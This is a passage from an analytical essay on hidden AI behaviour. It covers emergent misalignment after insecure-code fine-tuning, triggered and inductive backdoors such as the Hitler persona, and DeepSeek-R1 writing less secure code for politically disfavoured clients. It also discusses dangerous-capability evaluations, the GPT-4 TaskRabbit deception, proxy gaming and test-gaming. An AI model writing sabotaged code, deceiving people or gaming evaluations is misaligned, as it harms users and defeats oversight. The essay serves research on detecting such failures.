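Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution gives a rough idea of what a better estimate would take. Two teams search the same model separately and compare their lists. If one finds $n_1$ skills, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

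$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team lists 20 skills, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25, which leaves about five. The method assumes that skills are countable units and that each is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams would start with the obvious ones, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. The formula also leaves out any skill that neither team would ever think to test.

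## Cases of mixed or disputed origin

In the cases so far, either researchers had planted the behaviour or the developer reported that nobody had. The origin is less clear when someone plants one behaviour and gets another they never aimed for, or when outsiders find a behaviour that the model's developer has not explained.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The training set contained 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that the user didn't request and isn't told about. After this training, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to a follow-up paper, *Conditional misalignment*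 (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6 percent figure is the fairer estimate because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards for bringing out interesting behaviour.

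Betley and colleagues used two sets of models as controls. They trained one to answer the same requests with secure code, and the other to write the same insecure code for users who said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because it shows that the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The researchers' explanation was that giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user implies malice, which is absent when a teacher asks for it.

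Researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger. The Decoder reported that these models were strongly misaligned when the trigger was present and otherwise behaved normally. They misbehaved more often with the trigger than models trained to write insecure code in every case. Only about one answer in a thousand was misaligned when the trigger was absent.

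The researchers planted the link between the trigger and insecure code, but the trigger also came to control broad misbehaviour that they had not planted. Someone who read the training data would learn about the insecure code but have no obvious reason to expect the broader misbehaviour.

Later work has made the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also found it in a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, which gave misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time after narrow fine-tuning. When he trained the same model on the code datasets, the classroom version, meant as a control, did not lower the rate of misaligned answers. The rate was 4.5 to 8.0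 percent in copies trained on that version and 1.8 to 5.2 percent in copies trained on plain insecure code.

### Whether the misbehaviour was already there

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, suspected that fine-tuning on insecure code had worn away the model's earlier safety training and uncovered old behaviour, instead of creating new behaviour. He compared three versions of one model: the base model, the version its developer had trained to be helpful and safe, and a copy of that version fine-tuned on insecure code. He measured the probability each version assigned to a harmful answer about killing people. The probability was low for the safety-trained version, and higher for the base model and the insecure-code copy, which gave similar results.

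Nadaf examined a model before any narrow fine-tuning and found a small set of directions in its internal activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. These directions were largely the same in four unrelated subjects. When he blocked them throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When he added them to the model without fine-tuning it, the rate rose to as much as 45.4 percent. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which weakens the first result. The model had already been through safety training, so it is unclear when the structure formed.

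If Giordani and Nadaf are right, the fine-tuner planted a narrow habit and accidentally brought out a broad tendency to misbehave that was latent in the model before fine-tuning.

Its spread may also be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how often a trait appears outside the trained subject often follows from how often it appears within it. The relationship is a straight line after both rates are converted to positions on a bell curve:

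$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate within the subject, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate outside it, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the conversion. If $a=-1$ and $b=1$, a trait that appears in half of the answers on the trained subject would appear in 16 percent of other answers, and one that appears in 90 percent would appear in 61 percent.

Anyone who knows that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly hostile can use it for that purpose. The broad hostility would then be planted, even if the data and resulting weights were the same as in Betley and colleagues' experiment, where it was unplanned.

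### Triggers that nobody chose

Developers can try to counter emergent misalignment by diluting the bad data with good data, or by training the model on good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that either remedy can leave a model that passes the usual tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the bad data.

| Training | Cue in the prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
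|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish (GPT-4o) | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat (GPT-4o) | Answer formatted as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples (GPT-4o) | Answer formatted as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for a stated legitimate purpose (GPT-4.1) | Materials for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

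The fishing figure comes from a single question, the one with the strongest effect among the three that Dubiński and colleagues highlight, while the other figures are averages over all eight. The last row does not hold for GPT-4o, which reached only 0.3 percent with the classroom cue. That row still qualifies the original control result, because a model that looked harmless under standard questions turned out to have a trigger.

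The fish trigger is partly planted, because the researchers deliberately put poison only in the fish recipes. Nobody chose the Python format as a trigger, but it worked as one because insecure code comes in that format and ordinary chat does not. Dubiński and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that a model learns incidentally, which makes it similar to the natural trojans in classifiers. A developer could get the same result by accidentally including a batch of bad examples in a large training set.

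*Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, published by Betley and colleagues in December 2025, describes backdoors in which the model generalises to a trigger or behaviour that its training data do not contain. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment from that paper in which GPT-4.1 learned a few personal facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. These examples shared an unusual formatting instruction and were mixed with a much larger number of ordinary examples. The model behaved as usual unless given the instruction. It then called itself Hitler in 31 percent of answers when asked its name, and gave misaligned answers to 11 percent of the standard questions. The researchers had planted the facts and the formatting, but the misaligned views came from the model's own generalisation.

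Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the odd behaviour seem innocent, so that the model is less likely to carry it over to other settings. When they tested without any such instruction, the persona almost disappeared in nine of ten training runs. But when they repeated the training instruction, the model claimed to be Hitler in nearly every answer. The attempt to suppress one trigger had also created others that never appeared in training, including instructions with the opposite meaning and some that shared only a few words with the original. The same instruction could have no effect on one copy of the model and a 90 percent effect on another.

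### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

Researchers knew what had gone into the training data of the models above, but outsiders have no such record for DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells protection against insecure software.

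The test ran as follows:

1. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography.
2. It combined them with 121 descriptions of the client, such as a financial institution in Tibet or a group run by Uyghurs. The descriptions had no bearing on the task.
3. It sent each combination to the model five times, which made 30,250 answers per model. It ran the published weights directly, so that filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.
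4. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 answers as a check, and the automatic judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

Without a client description, 19 percent of the answers were vulnerable, compared with 27.2 percent for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or about eight percentage points.

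Each description produced 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times 0.81}{250}+\frac{0.272\times 0.728}{250}}\approx 0.038$$

The gap is then a little over two standard errors. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but if none of the 120 descriptions had a real effect, about six would still pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. CrowdStrike does not say whether it allowed for this. The pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone, because descriptions mentioning Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) or the Uyghurs also led to significantly worse code.

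R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time. In some cases, its written reasoning contained a full plan for the program, but it answered with a one-line refusal. Since CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, the refusals must come from training.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training to satisfy this requirement may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things. This association may then have affected the model's code, as a form of emergent misalignment.

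CrowdStrike's explanation is plausible, but it reverses the effect that Betley and colleagues found, in which training a model on insecure code led it to express harmful opinions. Here, political training would have led the model to write insecure code. A direct test would be to train a model to give the approved political answers, with no code in the training data, and then ask it to write code for a Tibetan client.

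The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, an earlier account of CrowdStrike's tests, mentions two other explanations. The model may follow rules to do worse work for certain groups, or there may be little good programming material connected with places such as Tibet. Tests with clients in an obscure, uncontroversial place could check the second explanation, but apart from the United States, every place or group on CrowdStrike's published list is politically charged. The article also gives a baseline of 23 percent and a rate above 42 percent for the Islamic State. If the worst code went to a terrorist group, the cause may be a general tendency to do worse work for disfavoured clients, of which Chinese politics is only one source.

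Other tests have found similar behaviour in other models, though they do not repeat CrowdStrike's experiment. In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor to the American government, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote more flawed code when the user seemed to work for the American government. In one task, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130 percent more vulnerabilities for a government agency than for a neutral user. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the fewest flaws of all five models. Booz Allen said its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

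*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a much smaller effect for Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the client was an American defence contractor. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on either.

### Evidence that could establish origin

An investigator has to ask how much likelier each finding $E$ would be if somebody had planted the behaviour than if it were a side effect:

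$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid E)}{P(\text{side effect}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{side effect})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{planted})}{P(E\mid\text{side effect})}$$

If a piece of evidence is five times as likely with sabotage as without it, someone who starts with a 10 percent suspicion of sabotage should end at about 36 percent, and someone who starts at 50 percent should end at about 83 percent. People who trust a supplier to different degrees can therefore reasonably disagree about the same test results.

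A folder in R1's training data of programming examples in which only Tibetan clients get insecure code would be the strongest evidence that the behaviour was planted. It would not be conclusive, since theory shows that a behaviour's origin cannot in general be determined from the data, but an innocent explanation would be hard to defend. Finding no such folder would be less informative, because inductive backdoors arise from data in which the final behaviour never appears, and *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can also plant a behaviour this way.

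Someone without access to the training data may still be able to recover some of it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that models with planted backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and that suitable prompts can often extract them, including the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the same effect. If such prompts led R1 to reproduce flawed programs for Tibetan clients, that would be strong evidence of planting. Microsoft also describes another sign of a backdoor, a sharp drop in the randomness of the output once the trigger appears. This sign would be less useful here because it suits a backdoor that forces one fixed reply, and insecure code can take many forms.

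DeepSeek could run CrowdStrike's tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If the gap for Tibet were already present before any political training, the most likely source would be text from the internet. If it appeared during a stage that contained political questions and no code, that would suggest the gap was a side effect of that training. Giordani's comparison of three versions of one model is a small example of this method.

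Timing alone can mislead, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code, its alignment held for the first eight of 40 steps, by which time the model had learned 93 percent of the coding task. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. The training data were of the same kind throughout, so an investigator who looked only for a change in the data at that point would not find one.

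**Specificity of the trigger.** A narrow trigger, such as an arbitrary string of characters that reliably switches on one behaviour, is good evidence of planting because it is hard to explain as an accident. R1's triggers are whole subjects, which looks more like a learned association. But planted triggers can be broad too. Microsoft found that variations on a planted trigger often work, though *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested 42 phrases on a model with one planted trigger and found less spread to related phrases than expected. An attacker could also choose a whole subject as the trigger. A broad trigger is therefore only weak evidence against planting.

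CrowdStrike also found the bias, often in a stronger form, in a smaller 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers. A narrow backdoor would probably not be passed on by that training unless the answers included its trigger, whereas a general attitude might be. However, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a study by the company CTGT in which a research model trained on a later DeepSeek model's answers did not reliably inherit its political censorship. CTGT sells models trained on other models' answers, though not on those of Chinese models. The study tested opinions rather than code, so both results can be right.

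The effect in R1 would be of little use to an attacker. Suppose a program has ten parts, each with a 19 percent chance of a serious flaw. The chance of at least one flaw is $1-0.81^{10}$, or 88 percent. Raising the rate for each part to 27.2 percent increases that chance only to 96 percent, so an attacker would usually have found a way in without the effect. So would anybody else, because the flaws are of ordinary kinds that need no secret key. The code in CrowdStrike's main example was not valid PHP and would not have run. A saboteur would also have little reason to make the model refuse almost half the requests from a target.

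A hidden behavior that would be of little use to a saboteur is less likely to be sabotage, but it could still be. A patient saboteur might prefer a small effect because it is easy to pass off as carelessness, much as Volkswagen's employees blamed mechanical faults.

Based on the published evidence, R1's insecure code is more likely a side effect than intentional. DeepSeek probably trained the refusals deliberately, however. Semafor reports that nobody has produced solid evidence that Chinese models contain hidden security backdoors.

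### When a defender needs to know

A company that wants safe code from R1 can act without knowing whether DeepSeek planted the bias. It can leave the client's name, location and politics out of the prompt, and test the model in the setting where it will be used, as CrowdStrike recommends. Like the payments company's code review, these steps help whether or not the bias was planted. Retraining is less dependable in both cases. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that planted triggers could survive safety training, and Dubiński and colleagues found much the same for triggers nobody had planted.

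Whether the flaw was planted matters more for trust in the supplier, since a planted flaw casts doubt on everything else the supplier provides. A good test result such as Kimi K2.5's deserves some weight if the insecure code is a side effect of training, but much less if a supplier planted it. Booz Allen recommends that the American government block Chinese models from its systems by default. That policy is easier to defend if the flaws are sabotage than if they are a side effect that occurs in only some Chinese models.

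Attribution requires even stronger evidence, because a government that accuses a company of sabotage, or a customer that sues one, has to show intent. Tests of the finished model are unlikely to be enough, though the training records, which DeepSeek holds, might be.

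## What came of treating unknown capabilities as a monitoring problem

Hendrycks and colleagues put hidden functionality under monitoring and set the same task for trojans and unplanned capabilities, which was to examine a model and report what was found in it. Hendrycks also co-wrote several later agendas, which soon began to treat the two separately.

### How the two halves came apart

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide to existential risk for machine learning researchers. It lists "malicious use, hidden model functionality, and emergent goals and behaviors" as things monitoring should identify. The list treats emergence separately from hidden functionality, whereas in 2021 emergent capabilities had been one of the two kinds of hidden functionality.

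Their appendix matches eight speculative hazards with research that might reduce them. One hazard is emergent functionality, which includes "unintended latent capabilities" that people may discover only once a model is in use. They match this hazard with anomaly detection and transparency (research on how a model works inside). They list trojan research under deception instead, as a "microcosm", a small and workable version of a harder problem, for studying treacherous turns. Trojans were thus still linked to sudden changes in behaviour, Hendrycks's original reason for including them, but no longer to skills.

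*Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 post by Hendrycks and a coauthor, reuses the old name in its entry on trojans, defining the area as identifying "hidden functionality embedded in models that could precipitate a treacherous turn". Only one sentence in the entry mentions emergent capabilities. It describes work on them as related and as concerning "different aspects of hidden functionality".

The post still pairs trojans with emergent behaviour elsewhere. Both appear in its list of eight things that anomaly detection might catch, and its entry on transparency mentions trojans together with "other latent unexpected functionality". Both methods could in principle find anything, so the post can easily name both targets. The post separates the two where it describes an established body of work, with its own attacks, defences and benchmarks, because only trojans had one.

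The post's criteria for choosing problems may also help explain why it has no entry on unknown capabilities, though Hendrycks does not say so. It covers only problems that suit experiments and that researchers can work on without making AI systems generally more capable. Trojan research meets the second criterion, since most of it develops attacks and defences. A search for unknown skills may not, because a method that brings out a hidden skill can make the model more useful to everyone, including people with bad intentions. Hendrycks raises a similar concern about lie detection, which might uncover hidden knowledge and so help people get more advanced behaviour from a model.

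Teaching followed the same division. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, offered a course that Hendrycks designed, Introduction to ML Safety. Its part on monitoring has one lecture on trojans and another on detecting emergent behaviour. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* describes the two lectures in terms that hardly overlap. The course team was interested in trojans mainly because the research might produce ways to detect treacherous turns. The other lecture is about behaviour that arises because it helps a model reach a goal. Its main example is proxy gaming, in which a model scores well on an imperfect measure of success by doing something its designers did not want.

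Proxy gaming is a fault in what a model aims for, and it can occur without any new capability. According to one participant's notes, *Summary of ML Safety Course*, the lecture also taught that capabilities are hard to predict and that grokking can make them appear suddenly. But the only detection method in those notes is for proxy gaming. It measures the distance between what a model does and what a trusted model would do.

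A smaller sign of the same imbalance is that the course's *Schedule* lists a coding assignment for the trojan lecture but none for the lecture on emergent behaviour. An instructor can give students a model with a trojan in it and mark whether they find it, but could not mark a search for unknown capabilities this way without knowing the answer.

A later textbook by Hendrycks separates emergent capabilities from trojans by whether there is an attacker. The summary of its chapter *Single Agent Safety* groups emergent capabilities with the lack of transparency in one sentence, and trojans with adversarial examples "and other attacks" in the next. A chapter summary is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the earlier documents.

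The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made the same division when it funded research. Its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years and was run jointly with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call's first sentence closely resembles the opening of the 2021 paper's abstract, and both describe AI systems that are growing in size, acquiring new capabilities and entering high-stakes use. The call asks for resilience to "unknown unknowns". It adds that safety may in some cases require ways to inspect a model's internal logic and find unexpected behaviour "that could not be found by black-box testing alone", which is close to the 2021 proposal to predict capabilities from weights.

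The call also excludes research on securing systems against adversaries. A project on poisoned training data would therefore probably have been ineligible, while a project on unplanned faults could apply, even if both used the same detector. For a project on natural backdoors, which are triggers found in clean models, eligibility might have depended on whether the applicant presented them as defects or as openings for an attacker.

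NSF kept only the unplanned kind of hidden functionality, and only part of that. It cited new capabilities as a reason for concern, but asked researchers to look for unexpected behaviour. Its examples of undesirable behaviour included prediction errors, crashes, unjustified confidence and the competent pursuit of an unintended objective, all of which are things a system does wrong. Applicants also had to state precisely what safety meant for their system and give rigorous evidence of it. They could do this for a fault, for example by specifying that a classifier must keep its answer when a small patch appears, but nobody can precisely specify the absence of a skill they have not thought of.

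### Tests with a decision attached

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a review by a student of the course, an engineer from the oil and gas industry, where safety work has a long history. He thought detecting abrupt gains in capability was very valuable, but found it "less clear what the implications are".

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing models for specified skills and using the results in decisions about training, release and security. They started from the same concern as the 2021 paper, that developers could train models with dangerous skills without seeking them. They named nine such skills: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (for instance, a model detecting whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (a model getting out of its computer and running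 copies of itself elsewhere).

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has one of these skills. Shevlane and colleagues paired it with an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model tends to use its skills for harm. They were concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough to cause such harm, assuming someone misuses the model or it pursues the wrong aims. The rule applies regardless of how the model acquired its skills.

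They proposed testing at four stages:

| Stage | What developers examine | What a worrying result can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | Earlier models and small experimental ones, to forecast the new model's results | A delay, different training methods or a smaller model |
| **During training** | The unfinished model, at regular intervals | A pause while researchers study the cause |
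| **Before release** | The finished model, with help from outside researchers and auditors | No release, or release under tighter conditions |
| **After release** | What the model does in use, and any update that could add risk | Changes to the service, or its withdrawal |

A little arithmetic shows why the last column matters. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit $B$, but also does a larger harm $L$ if the model has some dangerous skill, and that the developer puts the probability of that at $q$. Without a test, the developer should release the model only if $B$ is greater than $qL$. With a perfect test, the developer can release the model whenever the skill is absent, which is worth $(1-q)B$ on average. The value of the test is the difference:

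$$V = (1-q)B - \max(0,\; B - qL)$$

If $B$ is 10, $L$ is 100 and $q$ is 20 percent, a developer without a test should hold the model back and gains nothing. Having the test raises the average gain to 8. But the test is worth nothing, however accurate, if the developer would release the model regardless of the result.

Shevlane and colleagues seem to have had this danger in mind. They advise developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about when a model will come out. They also suggest having other projects ready for the computers, so that a pause in training does not leave expensive machines idle. Both measures make it easier to act on a bad result.

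Some of this testing had already begun. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and outside testers examined GPT-4's hacking skills and whether it could buy certain chemicals. In each case, the testers chose a skill and gave the model a task that required it.

This kind of test carries risks that a search for trojans usually does not. Trigger inversion can run on an isolated machine without affecting anyone, but testing for self-proliferation requires giving the model some contact with the outside world. In the GPT-4 evaluation, ARC used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues note that a badly run test of self-proliferation could let the model spread. Publishing the tests could also let other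 people train their own models on the questions or use the elicitation methods to bring out the same skills.

Planted backdoors are only a small part of this scheme, under security. Shevlane and colleagues recommend verifying that nobody has tampered with a deployed model and requiring two people to approve any change to it. Of their nine skills, cyber-offence comes closest to covering backdoors, because it includes a model that, as a coding assistant, puts subtle bugs into programs for later exploitation.

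The new approach also narrowed the search. The 2021 paper had recommended that large research groups scan for many capabilities that nobody had yet observed. Dangerous-capability evaluations instead measure how strong a model is in a skill that somebody already suspects it has. Most of the effort moved to what the 2021 appendix calls known unknowns.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out unknown threat models and skills that a model has but the whole research community has missed. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that this could make it perform much better. Even a careful, honest evaluation of GPT-3 at release would have become out of date without any change to the model.

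### What the framing gained

A developer who treats unknown capabilities as a monitoring problem can start looking for them without evidence of an attack or an accident, and without a theory of why skills emerge. Researchers still disagree about how many sudden jumps in skill are real and how many come from all-or-nothing scoring, but testing the finished model can reveal the skill in either case. Anthropic's researchers found Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits this way.

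The framing also brought in the idea that a detector should have a known error rate, which is the part of the 2021 proposal that later work on evaluations most needed. Shevlane and colleagues list 11 desirable qualities for a set of evaluations, such as covering many threats and bringing out latent skills, but a measured miss rate is not among them. An evaluator could satisfy the whole list without knowing whether the tests would find a hidden skill nine times in ten or three times in ten. Password-locked models and the auditing game for sandbagging provide such a measurement, though only for skills like the planted ones.

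Measuring a test's sensitivity is harder when the skill is dangerous. The direct way to check whether a test would catch a model that can design toxins is to build such a model, hide the skill and run the test. Shevlane and colleagues warn against doing this lightly, even for safety research. They compare some of this work to "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Evaluators can instead hide a harmless skill, such as mathematics, but then they have to assume that the test would work equally well on the dangerous one. They can also lock a dangerous skill that a model already has. This adds no new danger but is possible only for skills already discovered.

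The third gain was existing benchmarks, which mostly benefited trojan research. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that good datasets and benchmarks make a research goal concrete and attract many people to it. Hendrycks made a similar case for trojans in the 2022 post. The field was about five years old and had new benchmarks that researchers could improve on. Few people associated it with safety, so safety researchers could enter it and build careers there.

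These benchmarks measured how well detectors found triggers, so they gave little direct help to anyone looking for skills. They may have helped indirectly by making planted behaviour a familiar target for general tools. The same post criticises transparency researchers for missing their own goals, such as finding functionality that someone else has implanted. Three years later, general tools succeeded in the audit by Marks and colleagues, where success was easier to recognise because the red team knew the answer.

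### What it lost

Monitoring suits things that an operator doesn't want in a model, such as trojans, but operators often do want a model's skills. Two of the nine skills that Shevlane and colleagues list are long-horizon planning and AI development, and companies deliberately train for both. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a model made a good long-term plan would often go off when the model was working as intended, so its operators would soon ignore it.

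Shevlane and colleagues partly avoid this by leaving out skills that are useful for almost everything, such as browsing the internet. They also write that the riskiest scenarios combine several dangerous skills. This is probably right, but combinations are harder to test. Nine skills can form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, and testing each skill separately may not reveal what a model can do with several together. A user can also supply a missing skill, or get it from another person or AI system, so even a complete profile of one model is not enough to determine what somebody could do with it.

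The framing also assumes there is something normal to compare a model with. The course's method for detecting proxy gaming works because a trusted model sets the standard. The engineer who reviewed the course doubted even this method, arguing that a model that games its measure of success is doing exactly what its programmers asked for, so a detector would only measure how badly they had specified the goal. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replied with an example in which the best way to judge an answer is to ask a large group of people, but this is slow, so developers train the model on a quicker automatic score. He argued that a tool that could detect when the two measures diverge, without asking the people each time, would be very useful.

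Woodside's answer works for proxy gaming because the slow measure defines what the developer really wants. There is no such standard for a new skill. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention the need to know how a system differs from earlier ones, but comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't show which changes are dangerous, and most of the improvements it finds will be intended.

Even a correct test result does not settle what to do with a model, because the same result may be compatible with releasing it, restricting it or holding it back. Shevlane and colleagues partly addressed this problem by saying which decisions a test should inform, but they did not say how high a score on, for example, persuasion should stop a release.

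The most serious loss from treating unknown capabilities as a monitoring problem is prevention. The engineer objected that monitoring "does not seem to be a preventive barrier", because it identifies hazards after release and does not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. But a scan before release can prevent a release, and he himself included capability screening among the measures that would reduce the threat from emergent capabilities. Hendrycks lists a better version of the objection among the criticisms of anomaly detection: detection is sometimes only a protective measure, and in other dangerous industries preventive measures are preferable.

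Hendrycks and Mazeika make the difference explicit with an equation from the study of disasters:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

The multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact. A chemical company, for example, can reduce the hazard by using safer chemicals, exposure by building the plant far from any town, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Monitoring reduces exposure. A laboratory that finds a dangerous skill in a model and keeps the model private is like the company that builds far from town. The model still has the skill, so the exposure returns if someone steals the weights.

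A developer can reduce the hazard itself only by keeping the model from learning the skill or making it forget. The 2021 paper called for both. A year later, neither was among the 12 research problems that Hendrycks and Mazeika rated for importance, neglectedness and tractability. The nearest was power aversion, which would change what a model tends to do but not its skills. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* leaves out specific project ideas for brevity and refers readers to the 2021 paper for them, so Hendrycks had not necessarily given up on prevention. But a researcher who chose a topic from that paper's list or from Hendrycks and Mazeika's would not have come across prevention.

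These lists show what a small group of people emphasised, not how the whole field spent its time. Still, the emphasis is odd, because Hendrycks and colleagues argue in the 2021 paper's introduction that safety work has to start early. They cite an estimate from a report for the American defence department that about 75 percent of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. By the time anyone can scan a finished model, its developers have made most of those decisions, including what data to train it on.

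### Whether the 2021 paper is to blame

Hendrycks and colleagues placed the problem under monitoring in their 2021 paper, but their proposals went beyond detection. They asked for training methods that prevent or remove dangerous skills, and proposed extrapolating future capabilities from present trends. The paper's section on alignment also discusses unintended goals that emerge in models, such as self-preservation, and refers readers to the passage on emergent capabilities for ways to detect them.

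This shows that the paper did not ignore prevention. It is weaker evidence that the heading was harmless, because later documents kept only the heading. The lecture was on detecting emergent behaviour, and Hendrycks and Mazeika listed two ways to notice emergent functionality and none to prevent it. The 2021 proposals on forgetting and on training methods took up one paragraph, which begins after someone has already identified the dangerous capability. Read in order, the passage makes prevention a second step, for skills that monitoring has found.

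Shevlane and colleagues reversed that order in 2023. They wrote that the first line of defence is to avoid training models dangerous enough to pose an extreme risk. They recommended that developers forecast a planned model's results from smaller ones and, if the forecast is worrying, change the data, the design or the training tasks, or settle for a weaker model. Their paper is about evaluation, but it returns to much of what had received less attention when unknown capabilities were treated as a monitoring problem.

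But this kind of prevention depends on the developer getting warnings from tests on smaller models. A skill that nobody tests for gives no warning in a model of any size, and Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that some skills appear only at greater scale. Mythos Preview, for example, was far better at writing exploits than Anthropic's earlier models had suggested.

Developers can also spoil the tests by acting on them. If they train a model directly to pass an evaluation, a good score no longer means the model is safe. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to Volkswagen's deception, and add that it can also happen by accident when test questions get into the training data. They think their own advice creates a weaker form of the same pressure. If developers abandon the training methods whose models fail and keep those whose models pass, over many years the field may select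 for methods that produce models good at appearing safe, much as Ofria's test selected for organisms that could pass it.

The proposed remedy is to keep some evaluations private and limit their overlap with the training tasks. Suppose a developer removes texts about toxins from the training data and the model's score on a toxin test falls. The model may have lost the skill, or only the vocabulary the test used. To tell which, the developer needs a second test that played no part in the decision to remove the texts.
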